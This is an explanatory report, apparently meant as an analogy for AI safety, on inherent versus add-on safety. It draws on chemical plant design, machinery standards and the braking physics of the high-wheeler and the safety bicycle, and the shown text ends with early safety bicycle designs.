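# The safety bicycle as a model for inherently safe AI: designing a hazard out versus adding safety layers

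## What is the difference between inherent and add-on safety?

The high-wheeler, the bicycle of the 1870s with a tall front wheel, tended to throw its rider head first over the handlebars. The safety bicycle of 1885 greatly reduced that danger by changing where the rider sat, without adding a protective device. Can engineers also make artificial intelligence (AI) safer through its basic design, or must they always add checks around it?

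The terms used here come mostly from chemical plants and factory machines. A hazard is a feature of a system that can cause harm. Examples in *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) include a lawn mower's fast-spinning blade and the toxicity of chlorine gas. Risk also depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. A mower blade under a steel deck is the same hazard as a bare blade, but the risk is much lower.

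Inherent safety comes from removing or reducing a hazard through the basic design, while add-on safety comes from a separate device, program or procedure that controls a hazard still present. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) illustrates the difference with people who live by a river. They can build their village on high ground, or they can build it on the flood plain and put up dikes. Both villages may stay dry for a century, but the one on the flood plain will do so only if somebody maintains the dikes.

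### Flixborough and Kletz's lecture

Engineers had always removed dangers when they saw an easy way to do it, but they had no general method for it until after an accident in England. On Saturday 1 June 1974, an explosion wrecked the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough. According to *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by the British safety regulator HSE, it killed 28 workers and injured another 36 on the site, and 53 more injuries were reported outside it. The toll would have been higher on a weekday, when people would have been in the main office block.

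The plant's operators had found a crack in one of its reactors that March and fitted a bypass around it. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Murphy and Ackroyd have no doubt that the bypass's poor engineering was the main cause of the disaster. They add that the disaster would have been much less severe if the plant had held less flammable liquid, if the liquid had been cooler, or if the control room had been further away.

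Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, based his idea of inherent safety on the amount of hazardous liquid in a plant. Before the disaster, the Flixborough plant oxidised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, under pressure and above its normal boiling point, so any leak immediately became vapour and spray. The plant held a great deal of cyclohexane because only a little reacted on each pass and the rest had to be recirculated. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz wrote that the raw material was getting "free rides". The process was dangerous partly because it was inefficient, and a reactor that converted more cyclohexane on each pass would have needed a smaller stock.

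Kletz made the argument in a 1977 lecture to the Society of Chemical Industry in Widnes, titled "What you don't have, can't leak". The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a study of a pesticide plant in West Virginia, treats this lecture as the first full statement of the idea. Kletz questioned the habit of storing large quantities of flammable or toxic material, and asked whether processes had to run at such high temperatures and pressures. He used the phrase "intrinsically safer", but engineers later replaced "intrinsically" with "inherently" because "intrinsically safe" already had a technical meaning for electrical equipment.

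Kletz's proposal was more modest than his title suggested. In a passage of the printed version that Hendershot quotes in CEP (2012), an AIChE magazine, Kletz asked only that designers make a small stock of hazardous material one of their aims. He wrote that until then they had accepted whatever quantity the design happened to call for. He did not want to ban plants with large stocks, because some processes would always need them and he was sure that good design and operation could keep them under control.

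### Four ways to shrink a hazard

Chemical engineers now usually sort inherently safer design into four principles: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify. Kletz called minimising "intensification" and moderating "attenuation".

Minimising means using less of whatever is dangerous. Kletz's example, in an article for NEI Magazine, is the manufacture of nitroglycerine. In the old method, the ingredients reacted in large stirred pots that held about a tonne. Operators had to watch the temperature closely, and they sat on one-legged stools so that they would not fall asleep. Even so, the temperature sometimes rose and a pot exploded. Kletz thought most engineers would have added sensors and automatic valves, but the nitroglycerine engineers asked why the pot had to be so big. The process was slow because the ingredients took a long time to mix, although the molecules react quickly once they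 meet. So the engineers built a small reactor in which a fast stream of acid sucks in the glycerine and mixes with it almost at once. It held about a kilogram, gave about the same output, and cut the time the material spent inside from 120 minutes to two. If the acid stops flowing, the suction stops and so does the glycerine, without relying on a controller that might fail. The operator still needed an add-on, a blast wall, but one of reasonable size was now enough.

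Substitution means using something less dangerous for the same job. For example, a public swimming pool can disinfect its water with a solid chlorine compound instead of chlorine gas. Where the dangerous material has to stay, engineers can moderate it by using it in a milder form or under gentler conditions. Hendershot describes a plant that switched from pure ammonia to a 28 per cent solution in water. The change reduced the distance a hazardous cloud would travel downwind after a leak by a factor of up to ten, depending on the weather and the leak.

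Simplifying removes chances for error. Kletz mentions a plant where two valves were on different floors, so two people had to operate them together. Moving one valve next to the other removed the possibility of a misunderstanding between the two people.

### The usual ranking of measures

Many hazards remain after all this, and engineers then sort the available protections by what each one needs in order to work. The lawn mower again supplies the examples, all of them Hendershot's:

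- An inherent measure removes the hazard or makes it small enough to tolerate. A string trimmer cuts grass without a sharp spinning blade.
- A passive measure controls the hazard without sensing anything or moving. The deck of the mower keeps hands and feet away from the blade just by being there.
- An active measure detects a dangerous condition and responds. A "dead man" switch disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle.
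- A procedural measure depends on what people do, such as wearing steel-toed shoes and safety glasses.

(Hendershot also offers sheep as an inherently safer way to keep grass short, and concedes that keeping animals has safety problems of its own.)

The order reflects how many things have to go right. Kletz pointed out that nobody has to switch on fire insulation, but it can fall off, or a worker can remove it for an inspection and not put it back. An automatic water spray can fail, or the plant's managers can neglect it. A spray with a hand valve also needs an operator who is present and alert. Kletz complained that some companies go through the list backwards, because adding an instruction costs less than adding equipment, which costs less than a major change to the plant.

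Automatic protection still leaves a plant exposed to human error. The plant depends less on its operator, but it now depends on the people who design, install, test and maintain the equipment, who also make mistakes. The National Research Council adds an argument based on the worst case, in which every safeguard fails and the whole stock of a chemical escapes in the worst possible weather. An alarm or a sprinkler makes such a release less likely, while a smaller stock also limits how much harm it can do, whatever else goes wrong.

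The lower ranks are still necessary. Hendershot says that the order of reliability holds "usually (but not always)", and every real system has several hazards, some of which redesign cannot remove. A refinery can hold less gasoline at any moment, but it cannot make gasoline nonflammable, since burning is what makes it useful.

Machine builders use a shorter list, set out in ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery safety: design the hazard out, guard against what is left, and warn the user about what still remains. The edition in use dates from 2010. *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an account of the revision by the software firm IBF Solutions, reports that two drafts of a successor were voted down and that a third came out in August 2026. The second draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the three steps and explains their order. Safety that is part of the machine is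 likely to last, while experience shows that even well-designed guards can fail or be defeated, and users may not follow instructions. An earlier edition, ISO (2003), gave the same reason in almost the same words. According to the draft, people defeat guards that slow production, are awkward to use, or stop them from doing a task.

The draft includes stability under inherently safe design, where the factors for designers to consider include the geometry of the base, the distribution of weight and the movement of the centre of gravity. Similar factors changed between the high-wheeler and the safety bicycle. However, the standard does not cover pedal bicycles, because it applies only to machines with some drive other than direct human or animal effort.

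ISO defines inherently safe design more loosely than chemical engineers do. It includes a design change that lowers risk without a guard or protective device, even if the hazard stays the same. More reliable parts qualify, for instance, because people have fewer reasons to reach into a machine that jams less often. Chemical engineers require that the hazard itself be removed or reduced, and that this be "permanent and inseparable" from the process. The stricter definition suits the bicycle better, so this report uses "inherent safety" in that sense from here on.

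### Reserves, safe failure and the case for layers

*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) lists 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and groups them under four strategies. The first is inherently safe design. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016), which applies the four strategies to machine learning, illustrates this one with an airship that contains no hydrogen. The second is safety reserves. For example, a bridge with a safety factor of 2 can bear twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. The third is safe fail, which means that a system remains safe when it stops working as intended, as a circuit does when its fuse blows. The fourth is procedural safeguards, which include training, audits and posted warnings.

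The chemical list does not give reserves a rank of their own, but they should have one because engineers can be wrong. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) borrows a distinction from decision theory between cases where the probabilities are known and cases of uncertainty, where they are not. Design always involves some uncertainty. A material may fail in a way nobody has seen before, or the calculation itself may contain a mistake, and a calculation cannot easily correct for the chance that it is wrong.

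Hansson uses the *Titanic* as an example. Its hull had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger, and because people believed it was unsinkable, it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson then imagines a shipbuilder proposing a ship that really does seem unsinkable. Analysts calculate that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save, money that would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be a disaster.

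A designer who has removed a hazard may have misjudged which hazard mattered. This is a serious argument for adding safety layers, and it applies to inherently safe designs as much as to any others. An independent second barrier gives some protection against that mistake, and confidence in the first design cannot replace it.

### Safer, and against which hazard?

Engineers in this field say "inherently safer" rather than "inherently safe" because no design removes every hazard, and they use the term about a particular hazard. *Definition for Inherently Safer Technology in Production, Transportation, Storage, and Use* (2010), which AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security, defines the term as a comparison. One technology is inherently safer than another only for stated hazards, in a stated place, and for a stated group of people.

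A product can be inherently safer against one hazard and still need added protection against another. Water-based paint is inherently safer than solvent-based paint with respect to fire and poisoning by the solvent. But because it is less toxic, microorganisms can grow in it, which may spoil the paint and harm the user. Manufacturers can kill them with a biocide, which Hendershot notes is an add-on.

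Risk transfer means removing one hazard in a way that creates or enlarges another. Early refrigerators ran on substances such as ammonia, which is toxic and flammable, and sulphur dioxide, which is toxic and corrosive. In the 1930s manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons to eliminate those dangers. The new refrigerants did so, but they turned out to damage the environment, and industry has had to phase them out. Some home refrigerators now use isobutane, which is flammable, but in amounts as small as 120 grams.

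The new danger may also fall on different people. If a factory keeps a smaller tank of a chemical and takes more frequent deliveries, its neighbours are safer but people along the road are at more risk. Engineering cannot settle every such trade-off. Chemical Processing's *A New Spin on Safety* treats the choice between a material with a higher risk of cancer and one with a higher risk of fire as a value judgement, on which people may differ even when they agree on the facts.

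Protective devices can also create new hazards. The first car air bags sometimes killed children and small adults in collisions that would not otherwise have hurt them badly, and manufacturers later made the bags less forceful. For this reason, the ISO draft tells designers to check for new hazards whenever they apply a new measure in any of the three steps.

### The removal test

Kletz's remark about fire insulation suggests a simple way to tell inherent from add-on safety, which we can call the removal test. A protection is an add-on if someone can remove it and the system still does its job, but with the hazard back. The test is a working tool and isn't part of any of the schemes above.

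The guard on a power saw is an add-on, however strong it is, because someone can remove it and the saw will cut as well as before, with the blade exposed. A process that uses water in place of a flammable solvent has no separate protective part to remove. The water does the solvent's work, so the process stops without it, and bringing back the danger of fire would mean changing the process to use the old solvent again. Hendershot makes much the same point in CEP, that nobody can defeat the safety of an inherently safer design without changing the process itself.

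The removal test can also settle some cases that published schemes classify differently. The ISO draft lists pressure-limiting valves under inherently safe design, as a way to limit mechanical stress. Hansson instead groups a steam boiler's safety valve with devices that shut a system down when something goes wrong. A boiler with a blocked valve still makes steam and can burst, so the valve is an add-on by the removal test.

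A strong pressure vessel is harder to classify. Hendershot describes a reaction that could reach 120 pounds per square inch if it ran out of control, inside a vessel that can withstand 200. Some engineers call this inherently safer because nothing has to detect the pressure or respond to it. Others call it passive because the pressure can still arise and the steel only contains it. The removal test does not give a clear answer. Nobody can remove just the extra thickness of a wall, and without any wall there is no reactor. But a thinner vessel, strong enough only for normal operation, would make the same product and bring back the hazard, which is a reason to call the extra strength an add-on.

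Hendershot thinks the label does not matter much if the design is good, and for the owner of the plant that is probably right. But the thick vessel still differs in practice from a reaction that cannot build up such pressure, because steel corrodes and somebody has to keep inspecting the vessel for as long as the plant runs.

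## Why did the high-wheeler throw its rider, and what did the new geometry change?

A high-wheeler's pedals turned the front wheel directly, without gears, so each turn of the pedals moved the bicycle forward by one circumference of that wheel. A faster bicycle therefore needed a bigger wheel. Builders made the wheel as large as the rider's legs allowed, up to about 60 inches (1.5 m) across. One American model of 1886 weighed 16 kg and had a 53-inch (1.35 m) front wheel and an 18-inch (0.46 m) rear wheel.

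The pedals were on the hub of the front wheel, so the rider had to sit almost directly above it to reach them. Moving the saddle back made pedalling awkward, because the feet still had to turn beside the front axle. The usual brake was a metal "spoon" that a hand lever pressed against the front tyre. A rider could also slow down by resisting the pedals, but this too braked the front wheel.

Cyclists called a headfirst fall over the front wheel a "header". It could happen when the rider braked too hard or an obstacle stopped the wheel.

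### The pitch-over threshold

When a rider brakes, the road pushes backward on the tyres, but most of the mass is much higher up and tends to keep moving. This tends to tip the bicycle forward, pressing the front wheel down and lifting the rear one. The weight of the bicycle and rider acts behind the front wheel, so it resists the tipping and holds the rear wheel down.

The bicycle would rotate about the point where the front tyre touches the road. Let b be the horizontal distance from that point back to the centre of mass, which is the balance point of bicycle and rider together, and let h be its height above the road. If m is the total mass, a the deceleration and g the acceleration of free fall (9.81 m/s²), then braking has a forward turning effect of m × a × h, and the weight has an opposite one of m × g × b. The rear wheel lifts when the two are equal:

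m × a × h = m × g × b, so a/g = b/h

This deceleration is the pitch-over threshold. The mass cancels, so a heavy rider tips at the same deceleration as a light one whose centre of mass is in the same place. The wheelbase, or distance between the wheels, also cancels. *Technische Anforderungen an Fahrradbremseinrichtungen* (Bierbach, Bourauel and Seiniger, 2024), a study of bicycle brakes for the German transport ministry, includes the wheelbase in its equations for the load on each wheel, but it drops out once the rear load is zero. A longer bicycle helps only because it leaves room for the rider to sit further back.

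The ratio can also be expressed as the angle from the front contact point up to the centre of mass. *Can Physics Teaching be improved by Explanation of Tricks with a Motorcycle?* (2010) gives the example of a 45° angle, where b equals h and the rear wheel carries no load at a deceleration of 1 g. The threshold is lower if the centre of mass is more directly above the contact point.

### How hard could a high-wheeler brake?

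The position of the saddle largely determines the threshold, because a cyclist usually weighs much more than the bicycle (Klug, 2020, *Modeling and Control of Bicycle Dynamics*). For a high-wheeler, reasonable estimates based on the machine's general proportions are 0.25 m for b and 1.5 m for h, which give a threshold of 0.17 g, or about 1.6 m/s².

At that deceleration, a rider travelling at 20 km/h needs 9.4 m to stop, not counting reaction time. The result depends a good deal on the rider's exact position. The threshold would be 0.10 g with b at 0.15 m and 0.23 g with b at 0.35 m. Even at 0.23 g, the rider would need almost 7 m to stop.

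Modern cyclists often brake harder than this in routine riding. Huertas-Leyva, Dozza and Baldanzini (2019), in *E-bikers' braking behavior*, recorded six people riding electric bicycles in Gothenburg for a total of 32.5 hours. When the riders used both brakes, they slowed at an average of 1.84 m/s² in routine cycling and 2.40 m/s² in unexpected conflicts with other road users. A Dutch design manual cited in the study classes 1.5 m/s² as comfortable braking and 2.6 m/s² as an emergency stop. By the earlier estimate for the high-wheeler, the comfortable stop would bring the rear wheel close to lifting, and the emergency stop would throw the rider.

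The threshold is lower on a descent because part of the rider's weight pulls forward along the slope. It becomes (b/h) × cos θ − sin θ, where θ is the angle of the slope. On a hill that drops one metre in ten, the high-wheeler's threshold falls from 0.17 g to about 0.07 g, and stopping from 20 km/h takes about 24 m. On a hill of one in six, the threshold is about zero, so even holding a steady speed with the front brake would bring the rear wheel to the point of lifting.

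Viscount Bury's 1887 book on cycling recommended going downhill with both legs over the handlebars, so that a sudden stop would throw the rider forward onto his feet and clear of the machine. Safety engineers would now call this a procedural measure. It did not make a header less likely, and because the rider had to take both feet off the pedals, he could no longer use them to slow down.

A brake on the small rear wheel could not have thrown the rider, because the wheel loses grip as it lifts, but for the same reason the brake would have been too weak to replace the front one. If we assume good dry grip and 0.85 m between the axles, a formula that Bierbach and colleagues derive gives the high-wheeler a maximum deceleration of only about 0.09 g with a rear brake alone. At that rate, the bicycle would need 17 m to stop from 20 km/h.

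### What moving the rider achieved

The best figures for the later layout come from a dispute over American safety rules. In 1974 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission required bicycles with hand brakes to stop from 24 km/h within 4.57 m. Manufacturers objected that brakes powerful enough to meet the rule might send riders over the handlebars. In *The CPSC Road Test of Bicycle Braking Performance*, a study for the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS), Mordfin (1975) calculated how close the required stop came to doing so.

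Mordfin used a "typical bicycle" based on approximate averages from 52 real ones, with a wheelbase of one metre. With a 68 kg rider, its centre of mass was 0.60 m behind the front axle (b) and 0.85 m above the road (h). The simple ratio b/h is 0.71. Mordfin's fuller calculation gives 0.70 g, because the spinning front wheel adds a little to the forward rotation as it slows. Two other bicycles in the study had thresholds of about 0.83 g with the same rider.

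The typical bicycle could therefore pass the official test, which required a deceleration of about 0.56 g, with some margin. The high-wheeler would have needed an estimated 13.6 m to stop, almost three times the permitted distance, however good its brakes were.

Other work gives similar results. *Investigating Novel Bicycle Braking Systems for Preventing Over-The-Handlebar Flips*, a student review by Situa, reports that Klug and colleagues (2017) used a measured centre of mass to calculate a limit of about 7 m/s², or 0.71 g, for a trekking bicycle with an average adult rider. Earlier studies that Huertas-Leyva and colleagues cite put the threshold between 5.4 and 7.0 m/s². The German researchers measured 14 new bicycles and calculated that, with an 82 kg rider, every one could exceed 6 m/s² with the front brake before pitching over. Their road tests confirmed the calculated values for the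 rear brake, but not always those for the front, because the new brake pads had not yet worn in.

None of these machines is an 1885 safety bicycle, but they have the same basic layout, with the rider between two wheels of moderate size. The change had two parts, and the formula can separate them:

| Position of the rider | b (m) | h (m) | Threshold | Stop from 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-wheeler (estimate) | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.17 g | 9.4 m |
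| Lowered only | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.29 g | 5.3 m |
| Moved back only | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.40 g | 3.9 m |
| Lowered and moved back (typical bicycle of 1975) | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.71 g | 2.2 m |

Moving the rider back raised the threshold more than lowering the rider did, and together the two changes raised it about fourfold. The common description of the safety bicycle as "low and between the wheels" is therefore only a rough guide, since a high seat can be safe if it is far enough back. A rider as low as on the 1975 bicycle, but only 14 cm behind the front wheel's contact point, would go over as easily as on the high-wheeler.

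One of the 14 German test machines was a "long john", a cargo bicycle that carries its load in front of the rider and has more than two metres between its axles. The measurements imply a ratio of about 1.8 with the rider on board, well beyond what the grip of an ordinary road allows, compared with about 0.73 for a light mountain bike in the same group. Luggage usually helps too, because a rack is lower than the saddle and normally further back, so the load moves the centre of mass down and to the rear.

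The new geometry also gives the rider more time to recover. Once the rear wheel leaves the ground, b shrinks as the bicycle tips, so the same braking becomes more dangerous. The bicycle falls forward by itself once the centre of mass is directly above the contact point. The estimated high-wheeler has to rotate by less than 10° to reach that position, and the typical bicycle of 1975 by about 35°.

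This protection passes the removal test. It consists of where the rider sits, so nobody can remove it and leave the rest of the bicycle working as before. Someone would have to rebuild the frame to bring the hazard back.

A rear-wheel brake made some early safety bicycles safer still, because it could not cause a header. Princeton University's *The Safety Bike* describes an 1892 Columbia with a rod-operated brake of this kind. The new layout also made rear braking more effective. For the 1975 proportions, the German formula gives a deceleration of about 0.26 g on a dry road, nearly three times the high-wheeler's.

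### When an obstacle stops the wheel

A rider who never touches the brake can still go over the front wheel by hitting a stone or a rut. Here the smaller wheel is a disadvantage. When a freely rolling wheel meets the edge of a step, the edge pushes on it along a line through the axle, partly upward and partly backward. With a step 5 cm high, the backward push is about 40 per cent of the upward push on a 1.35 m wheel, and about 60 per cent on the 66 cm wheel of a typical modern bicycle. The small wheel also climbs the step over a shorter distance, so the jolt is sharper. It drops further into holes too, sinking more than 3.5 cm into a gap 30 cm wide, compared with less than 2 cm for the large wheel.

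Whether the blow throws the rider depends on the rider's position, because the blow rotates the bicycle forward if its line of force passes below the centre of mass. If the wheels are rigid and the rider stays fixed to the saddle, any step higher than about 3 cm does this to a high-wheeler of the estimated dimensions, compared with about 11 cm for the typical bicycle of 1975. In this simplified calculation, the rider's new position more than makes up for the smaller wheel.

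The new geometry does not help much when the front wheel stops dead, for example in a deep rut. The whole bicycle then swings about the front wheel's contact point, and the rider goes over if the swing has enough energy to lift the combined centre of mass of bicycle and rider over that point. If the two are treated as a single mass there, this takes a speed of only 2.3 km/h on a high-wheeler, slower than a normal walk, and about 8.5 km/h on a typical modern bicycle. Most people cycle faster than that, and at 20 km/h both riders would be thrown, though the rider of the modern bicycle would fall a shorter distance.

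So the safety bicycle was inherently safer against headers caused by braking and, to a lesser degree, by small obstacles. Its geometry gave almost no protection against a complete stop at ordinary speed.

### The header that remained

The new layout reduced the hazard under braking but did not remove it. A modern bicycle can still pitch over if its tyres grip well enough for it to reach the deceleration at which the rear wheel lifts. The friction coefficient, which is the largest horizontal force a tyre can get from the road as a fraction of the load on it, limits that deceleration. With a coefficient of 0.5, no brake can slow a bicycle on level ground at more than about 0.5 g. If the bicycle reaches this limit before the rear wheel lifts, the front wheel skids instead, which can also bring the rider down.

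The high-wheeler pitched over at a deceleration of 0.17 g, far below the grip of almost any road. On modern bicycles, the limits for pitching over and skidding are close together. Mordfin quotes handbook friction coefficients of 0.67 to 0.71 for dry asphalt, and one manufacturer's range of 0.54 to 0.95 for pavements. The typical bicycle could therefore pitch over on some dry roads and would skid on others. By Mordfin's figures, two of the three bicycles could not pitch over on a surface with a coefficient of 0.75, so Situa's claim that a bicycle will always pitch over before its wheels lock on dry pavement is too strong. On a wet road, the front wheel is more likely to skid.

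Tests in the 1970s gave mixed evidence of how often riders pitched over. One manufacturer told the regulators that its riders would refuse to do the braking test with full force on the levers. But an independent laboratory ran more than 200 tests without limiting the force, and the rear wheel never lifted as long as the rider stayed seated. Several riders pitched over in the NBS's own tests, but on a surface with an exceptionally high coefficient of friction of 1.22.

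The formula holds only if the rider stays seated, because it treats bicycle and rider as one rigid body. In *Braking and Turning Your Bicycle*, a practical guide, Brown and Allen report the cycling writer Jobst Brandt's theory that most such falls happen mainly because the rider fails to brace with the arms against hard braking, not because of the braking itself. The rider slides forward until the thighs hit the handlebars, and the bicycle flips. They advise riders to brace themselves, move back on the saddle, and practise releasing the brake as soon as the rear wheel lifts. They consider the accident extremely rare among people who have learned to use the front brake.

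Many people have not learned this. Four of the six Gothenburg riders favoured the rear brake, and some used only one brake even in a sudden conflict. The study suggests fear of losing control as one possible reason but does not establish the cause. Riders therefore need more distance to stop. At the 2.40 m/s² the riders averaged with both brakes in a conflict, stopping from 20 km/h takes 6.4 m, almost three times the shortest distance the geometry allows.

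### Adding protection to the safer design

Engineers are now trying to reduce the remaining hazard electronically. An ordinary anti-lock brake is not enough, because it reacts to a front wheel that is about to lock, and a bicycle can pitch over while that wheel is still rolling normally. Maier (2018), in *Modellbasierte Entwicklung eines aktiven Sicherheitssystems für elektrifizierte Fahrräder*, therefore built a rideable prototype with two separate functions for a hydraulic brake. The anti-lock function uses a speed sensor to calculate how quickly the front wheel is slowing. In tests, it prevented the wheel from locking except below 10 km/h. The anti-rollover function measures the frame's vertical acceleration and how fast it is tipping. When these show that the rear wheel is lifting, it changes the brake pressure to bring the wheel back down. Bosch, an industrial partner in the project,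 has since patented a system that reduces the front brake force when the bicycle's angle and its rate of change indicate that the rear wheel is lifting.

Systems like these are add-ons by the removal test. If one is removed, the bicycle still rides and brakes, but a hard pull on the front lever can again throw the rider. These systems can keep the rider below the pitch-over threshold but cannot raise it, because it depends only on b and h. They also need working sensors, valves and a charged battery.

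A simpler device, which Situa also reviews, puts a spring in the brake cable so that the rider has to pull the lever further for the same force. It needs no electricity and makes a sudden grab less violent. But a frightened rider can still reach the full braking force by pulling the lever all the way.

It is too early to say how much the electronic systems help. Bierbach and colleagues found no bicycles with anti-lock brakes in the German accident database they consulted, and advised the government to allow such brakes without requiring them. They gave the same advice on systems that detect rear-wheel lift, because the bicycles that would benefit most, light ones with a high, forward centre of mass, usually have no electrical supply. Electric bicycles could power these systems but often have little tendency to pitch over.

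Basic research on braking is also incomplete. Skatulla and colleagues found little work on the early part of a pitch-over, when reducing the brake pressure can still stop it, so they built a bicycle with motion sensors to study it (*Instrumented Bicycle for Experimental Investigation of Braking Dynamics*, 2023). *Theoretical Investigation and Simulation of a Brake-by-Wire Based Bicycle Wedge Brake* (2026) presents first steps towards a new type of brake that is electrically operated and has anti-lock control.

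### A lower bicycle topples sideways faster

Princeton University says that the rider's new position made the bicycle "much more stable". This is true of tipping forward, but in one respect the bicycle became less stable sideways. A bicycle that leans slightly behaves like an upside-down pendulum, and a short pendulum falls faster than a long one, which is why a broom is easier to balance on one's palm than a pencil. If nobody steers or shifts their weight, a small lean soon starts to double at regular intervals, which are proportional to the square root of h, the height of the centre of mass. The lean doubles about every 0.27 seconds when h is 1.5 m and about every 0.20 seconds when h is 0.85 m, so the rider with the lower centre of mass has roughly a quarter less time to correct it.

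In practice this drawback is small. A moving rider corrects a lean by steering into it, and people learn to do that quickly enough on either machine. A rider on a low saddle can usually put a foot on the ground when the bicycle stops, which a rider above a 1.35 m wheel cannot do. If the bicycle falls over, the lower rider also hits the ground more gently, because a mass that topples from 0.85 m lands at about 4.1 m/s, compared with about 5.4 m/s from 1.5 m, and with a little over half the energy.

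## Why did the safety bicycle replace the high-wheeler?

A builder in the 1870s could have lowered the rider by fitting a smaller front wheel, but the bicycle would have been slower. At 60 turns of the pedals a minute, a 54-inch (1.37 m) wheel travels at 15.5 km/h and a 36-inch (0.91 m) wheel at 10.3 km/h. To keep up, the rider on the smaller wheel would have to pedal at 90 turns a minute. Riders bought the high-wheeler for its speed, which depended on the same large wheel that seated them dangerously high. The large wheel also gave a smoother ride, which mattered on solid rubber tyres.

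From the mid-1870s, inventors tried to reduce the high-wheeler's danger without giving up its speed. Some barely changed the machine, others moved the rider, and a few redesigned the bicycle around a different driving wheel.

### Techniques and devices

Viscount Bury advised high-wheeler riders to go downhill with both legs over the handlebars, which required no change to the machine. He published this advice in 1887, when a cautious rider could already buy a low safety bicycle instead.

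Inventors in several countries went slightly further with a "Safety Handle Bar". In his history *Bicycle*, Herlihy (2004) explains that a spring released the bar when a falling rider's thighs pushed against it. In theory, the rider could then land running. The device worked only after a header had begun, so it could not prevent one.

One cause of headers was a slip of the foot. *On the Construction of Modern Cycles* (1885), a paper by the engineer Robert Edward Phillips for the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, explained that if a rider lost the pedal while pushing hard, the body's weight moved in front of the axle and the rider went over. Some makers fitted pedals with upturned side plates to hold the foot, but the foot could jam between them just when the rider needed to jump off. Phillips therefore designed a pedal with two small levers that gripped the foot only while it pressed down.

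The Springfield Roadster, an American high-wheeler, had a different drive, with levers and a clutch. According to *Springfield Roadster Bicycle, 1887*, The Henry Ford museum's record of an advertisement, most high-wheelers pivoted forward about the axle when they hit an obstacle, but the Roadster's drive kept pushing the wheel so that it could climb over. The maker called it "the only Absolutely Safe Wheel" against headers. That claim was too strong, because a clutch may help a wheel over a stone but does not help a rider who brakes too hard. Whether hard braking causes a header depends on the rider's position.

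### Moving the rider back

The British firm Beale and Straw patented the Facile in 1879. Its pedals were on the ends of long levers, which the rider pushed up and down in short arcs instead of circles. The levers let the rider sit further back, though almost as high as on a high-wheeler. In 1883 J. H. Adams rode a Facile 242 miles (389 km) in 24 hours, a record at the time.

Singer and Company's 'Xtraordinary also had levers, and its front fork sloped backwards to move the rider's weight further behind the axle. Phillips noted that this safer position allowed a larger driving wheel with little loss of safety. A designer could therefore trade some safety for more speed.

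In 1884 the Coventry firm Hillman, Herbert and Cooper introduced the Kangaroo, which reduced the front wheel to 36 inches. A chain on each side made the wheel turn faster than the pedals, so the bicycle went as far on each turn of the pedals as a high-wheeler with a 60-inch wheel. It sold well, and several British firms took out licences to make their own versions. But Herlihy says riders could still pitch over the front wheel. That fits the mechanics, because lowering the rider does less to prevent this than moving the rider back.

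### Did the American Star exchange one fall for another?

The American inventor George Pressey reversed the high-wheeler's layout in his Star, patented in 1880, which had the small wheel in front and the large driving wheel behind. The H. B. Smith company of New Jersey built it and hired performers to show how safe it was. One of them, John Stout, rode a Star down the steps of the Michigan state capitol.

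Herlihy says that the Star's design eliminated the header and that at worst riders fell off the back. The mechanics support the possibility of a backward fall. A bicycle tips backward when it accelerates too hard for how far its centre of mass is ahead of the rear wheel's contact point, just as a high-wheeler tips forward when it brakes too hard. If the Star's rider sat as close to the rear wheel's contact point as a high-wheeler's rider did to the front one, an acceleration of about 0.17 g would lift the front wheel, and so would a steady climb of about one in six. The Star's levers worked independently, so a rider could push both at once for a fast start, which made a backward fall more likely.

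The Star therefore shifted some risk from forward falls to backward ones, but this was probably an improvement. Brakes and obstacles can stop a bicycle at any speed, while a cyclist can accelerate hard only briefly and usually from a low speed. A rider who falls backward at the start of a climb is also moving much more slowly than one who goes over the handlebars on a descent. Confirming this would require accident records.

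### How the chain separated speed from wheel size

With a chain, the distance a bicycle travels for each turn of the pedals depends on the gear as well as the wheel:

distance per turn = π × wheel diameter × (teeth on the pedal sprocket ÷ teeth on the wheel sprocket)

A sprocket is a toothed wheel that a chain runs on. If the sprocket at the pedals has more teeth than the one on the driving wheel, the wheel turns more than once for each turn of the pedals. Cyclists described this gearing by the size of the high-wheeler that would travel as far per turn.

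| Machine | Driving wheel | Turns of the wheel per turn of the pedals | Equivalent high wheel | Distance per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-wheeler | 54 in | 1 | 54 in | 4.3 m |
| Kangaroo (1884) | 36 in | 1.67 | 60 in | 4.8 m |
| Rover (1885) | 30 in | 1.67 | 50 in | 4.0 m |

A short rider could now have as high a gear as a tall one. Phillips thought this explained why the geared machines went so well, although they were no lighter than high-wheelers and lost more effort to friction. The chain also let designers move the pedals away from the driving wheel's hub, so the rider no longer had to sit above that wheel.

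The chain was part of the bicycle's drive, not a protective device, but it allowed the designer to remove the large wheel that had forced the rider into a dangerous position.

Inventors patented chain drives in the 1860s, but the chains of the time were too poor for the drives to be practical. Hans Renold, a Swiss engineer in Manchester, then patented a chain with rollers and bushings that reduced friction. James Starley, a Coventry manufacturer, used it on tricycles in the late 1870s. The chain had therefore already worked on tricycles before it made the low bicycle practical.

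### Lawson's two attempts

The English engineer Henry Lawson proposed the Safety Bicycle in 1876. Instead of a chain, it had treadles that drove a large rear wheel, and the rider sat low enough for both feet to reach the ground. But Herlihy describes the rider as sitting almost directly above the small front wheel. If so, the design would have reduced the height of a fall more than the chance of one. The machine was briefly fashionable in the seaside town of Brighton in 1878, and Herlihy suggests that a rickety ride may have ended its popularity.

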